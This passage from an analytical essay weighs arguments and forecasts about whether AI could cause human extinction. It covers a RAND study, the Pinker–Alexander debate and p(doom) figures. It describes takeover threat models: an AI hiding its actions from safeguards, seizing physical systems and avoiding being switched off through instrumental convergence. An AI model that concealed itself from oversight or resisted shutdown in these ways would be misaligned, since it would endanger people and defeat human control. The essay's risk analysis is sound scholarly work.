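Such connections can greatly change the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 36% chance of becoming capable enough and gaining enough power. If safeguards, institutions and intervention each have an independent 50% chance of failing, all three fail 12.5% of the time, and the chance of extinction is 4.5%. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be good or bad at concealment. If it is good, each protection has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is bad, each has a 10% chance. Each protection still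 fails half the time overall, but the chance that all three fail rises to 36.5%, and the chance of extinction rises to 13%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how reliable each protection is, yet one could estimate a risk below Hubinger's 10% and the other a risk above it.

The claim that no step toward extinction has happened is true only if partial failures are ignored. No known AI has the power to destroy humanity, and people can still switch systems off. But capability and access are gradually increasing, and some protections have been inadequate. Even if the claim were entirely true, it would be weak evidence about the next decade, because it would mean the protections had never been tested.

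### What RAND found

The five links don't include a reason for the AI to kill everyone or a way to do it, and adding these would help the sceptics' case. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study of how an AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three familiar threats and found that one, climate change, had two very different versions.

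| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | A combination might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach people who isolated themselves |
| Climate change from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
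| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | A few hundred megatons would leave nowhere habitable, if the AI could evade international monitoring |

A forecaster should give extinction a lower probability than a catastrophe that kills most people, because extinction requires nearly everyone to die. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of them.

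The team also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept working after society collapsed. The first condition is a serious obstacle. Lifland argued about *AI 2027* that even an AI that had taken over might leave humans alive, because doing so would use very few of its resources.

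Vermeer's answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that it is "not absurd to say it could". He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Neither statement gives a probability. The study's hypothesis was that no path to extinction existed, so any path would count against it, whether its probability was one in a billion or 10%. The study also sets no upper limit on the risk, because an AI might find a method the team did not consider.

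This gap matters for Vermeer's policy proposals. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". But an uncertain catastrophe may be likely or unlikely. Giving up the benefits would be much easier to justify if the risk were 10% than if it were one in a billion, and the study doesn't help a government choose between those figures. Vermeer's other proposals are easier to defend because fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance of pandemics would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

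### How much of the danger comes from AI?

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks why people worry about AI when the weapon in many extinction scenarios is a virus or a nuclear bomb. He defines risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. He argues that if somebody can make a virus that kills everyone, AI may only hasten an invention people would have made anyway. The sensible response would be to improve public health and punish anyone who makes dangerous viruses, whatever tools they use.

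Inventing a weapon sooner can still add a lot of risk, because people have less time to prepare. AI might also enable more people to make it. Suppose a manufactured virus has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year without AI and a 0.3% chance with it. AI then raises the ten-year risk from about 1% to about 3%. It would be responsible for two-thirds of the risk, even though a virus would cause all the deaths.

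Benthall is more convincing about expertise. Whether such a virus is feasible is a question for biologists, and how well societies would withstand it is a question for social scientists. An AI researcher knows a lot about capabilities and safeguards but may know no more than other educated people about epidemics or governments. An essay in the British magazine Prospect complains that coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed the people who make the technology must know best. The limits of their expertise are a good reason to trust their estimate less, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

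The same essay argues that the framing of the debate distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. This resembles Nordmann's argument that ethical concern is scarce. The objection concerns how much attention extinction deserves, not how likely it is.

### Does uncertainty favour safety?

The argument about long chains of reasoning was already familiar in 2023. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes the Harvard psychologist accusing people worried about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Cowen called this harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

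That year, Cowen argued that the longer people reason about a future they can't foresee, the more pessimistic they become. It is much easier to imagine how something could be destroyed than to imagine all the adjustments that might hold a changed society together.

The experiments on imagined outcomes give Cowen's argument some support, since people who explained a hypothetical event came to think it more likely. But the argument doesn't show how large the bias is. Someone who cut their estimate of the risk from 40% to 20% to allow for it would still have good reason to be alarmed. Experts who spend little time on the subject may have the opposite bias, because they have never thought through how a disaster might happen.

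Scott Alexander replied that uncertainty does not imply safety. If nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, nobody can predict that it will be harmless. He is right, and a sceptic who calls the probability of extinction unknowable can't also claim to know that it is tiny. But his argument doesn't support an estimate of 10% or 50% either. A forecaster still needs a starting estimate, which depends on the choice of reference class. No past invention has killed everyone, but none could make plans, so past inventions may be a poor guide to advanced AI.

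### Alexander and Pinker in 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead published an open letter, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Pinker argued that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and gave the example of the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.

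Pinker also argued that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. In the passage of the letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker replied that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument depends only on this. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalled a joke paper which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human because size can mean height, width or weight, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

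He also had evidence from earlier arguments. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated what language models could do and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

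Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. Nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below human ability, and a machine with uneven skills can keep improving at its weakest ones. But he hasn't answered Pinker's remark about experiments. A brilliant AI might still have to wait weeks for cells to grow or for a factory to deliver parts, and these delays would give people time to notice and respond. More importantly, an argument that AI will become smarter supports only the first of the five links.

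Pinker's objection about dominance concerns motive. He also made it in an earlier exchange, and readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had not addressed "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach that goal. This idea is a reply to the claim that dangerous AI must have human-like ambitions, but it doesn't establish that real systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly, or that engineers can't build one that accepts being switched off. Carlsmith treated this as an uncertain premise and gave it a probability of 40%.

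Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do than their exchange suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander (2026) had set out his position in June in *My AI Opinions*. According to IT之家, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%, and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. The probability of extinction matters most in deciding whether to slow development, because a slowdown would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks.

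### Harford on p(doom)

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but people mean different things by "doom". According to Axios, some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the *Financial Times*, questioned whether exchanging such numbers is useful at all.

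Harford points out that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting doesn't suit forecasts of extinction. He describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which avoids part of this problem. AI forecasters estimate the chances that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller disasters and use them to check the method.

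| Forecaster | What AI does | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| Alexander | Causes human extinction | Not stated | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Causes a catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10% to 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Causes "doom" | Not stated | 99.99% |
| AI forecasters | Kill roughly a billion people | 2030 | Less than 0.5% |
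| AI forecasters | Kill roughly a billion people | 2050 | Less than 5% |

Only Hubinger's figure and the AI forecasts have deadlines, and they conflict. Human extinction caused by AI would also count as AI killing a billion people, so the AI forecasts imply a risk of extinction below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than twice that, for a period ending about 14 years earlier. For comparison, the AI forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

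The AI forecasts are not a neutral judgment of Hubinger's position, because the forecasting systems learned from human writing and may repeat opinions common in it. Smaller disasters will help to test the systems, but those that forecast thefts and accidents accurately may not do the same for an AI takeover, which would have different causes. If AI caused many more deaths than the systems predicted, that would be a good reason to raise the estimates for larger disasters too.

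Harford also argues that an accurate number can be useless. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company had not considered whether the power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to guard laboratories, inspect AI companies or restrict chips. The figure does help the government decide how much to spend on the problem, which a story without a probability can't do.

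### Points still in dispute

People who fear extinction have a good answer to those who say intelligence is too vague to extrapolate, and to those who take ignorance as a reason not to worry. They have done much less to show that a superintelligent AI would want to kill everyone or would be able to. Hubinger could improve his case by giving a probability for each step and describing what he expects the world to look like at that point. Carlsmith did this in 2021, which let critics dispute individual premises.

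Sceptics are right that a possible path isn't necessarily a probable one and that inside knowledge of AI doesn't make someone an authority on pandemics. Their five-link argument is weaker because it overlooks that several protections could fail for the same reason. Few of them have given a numerical estimate. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that he would worry more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. He could make his view easier to test by naming an ability he expects AI to lack in 2030 and saying how much he would raise his estimate of the risk if AI gained it sooner.
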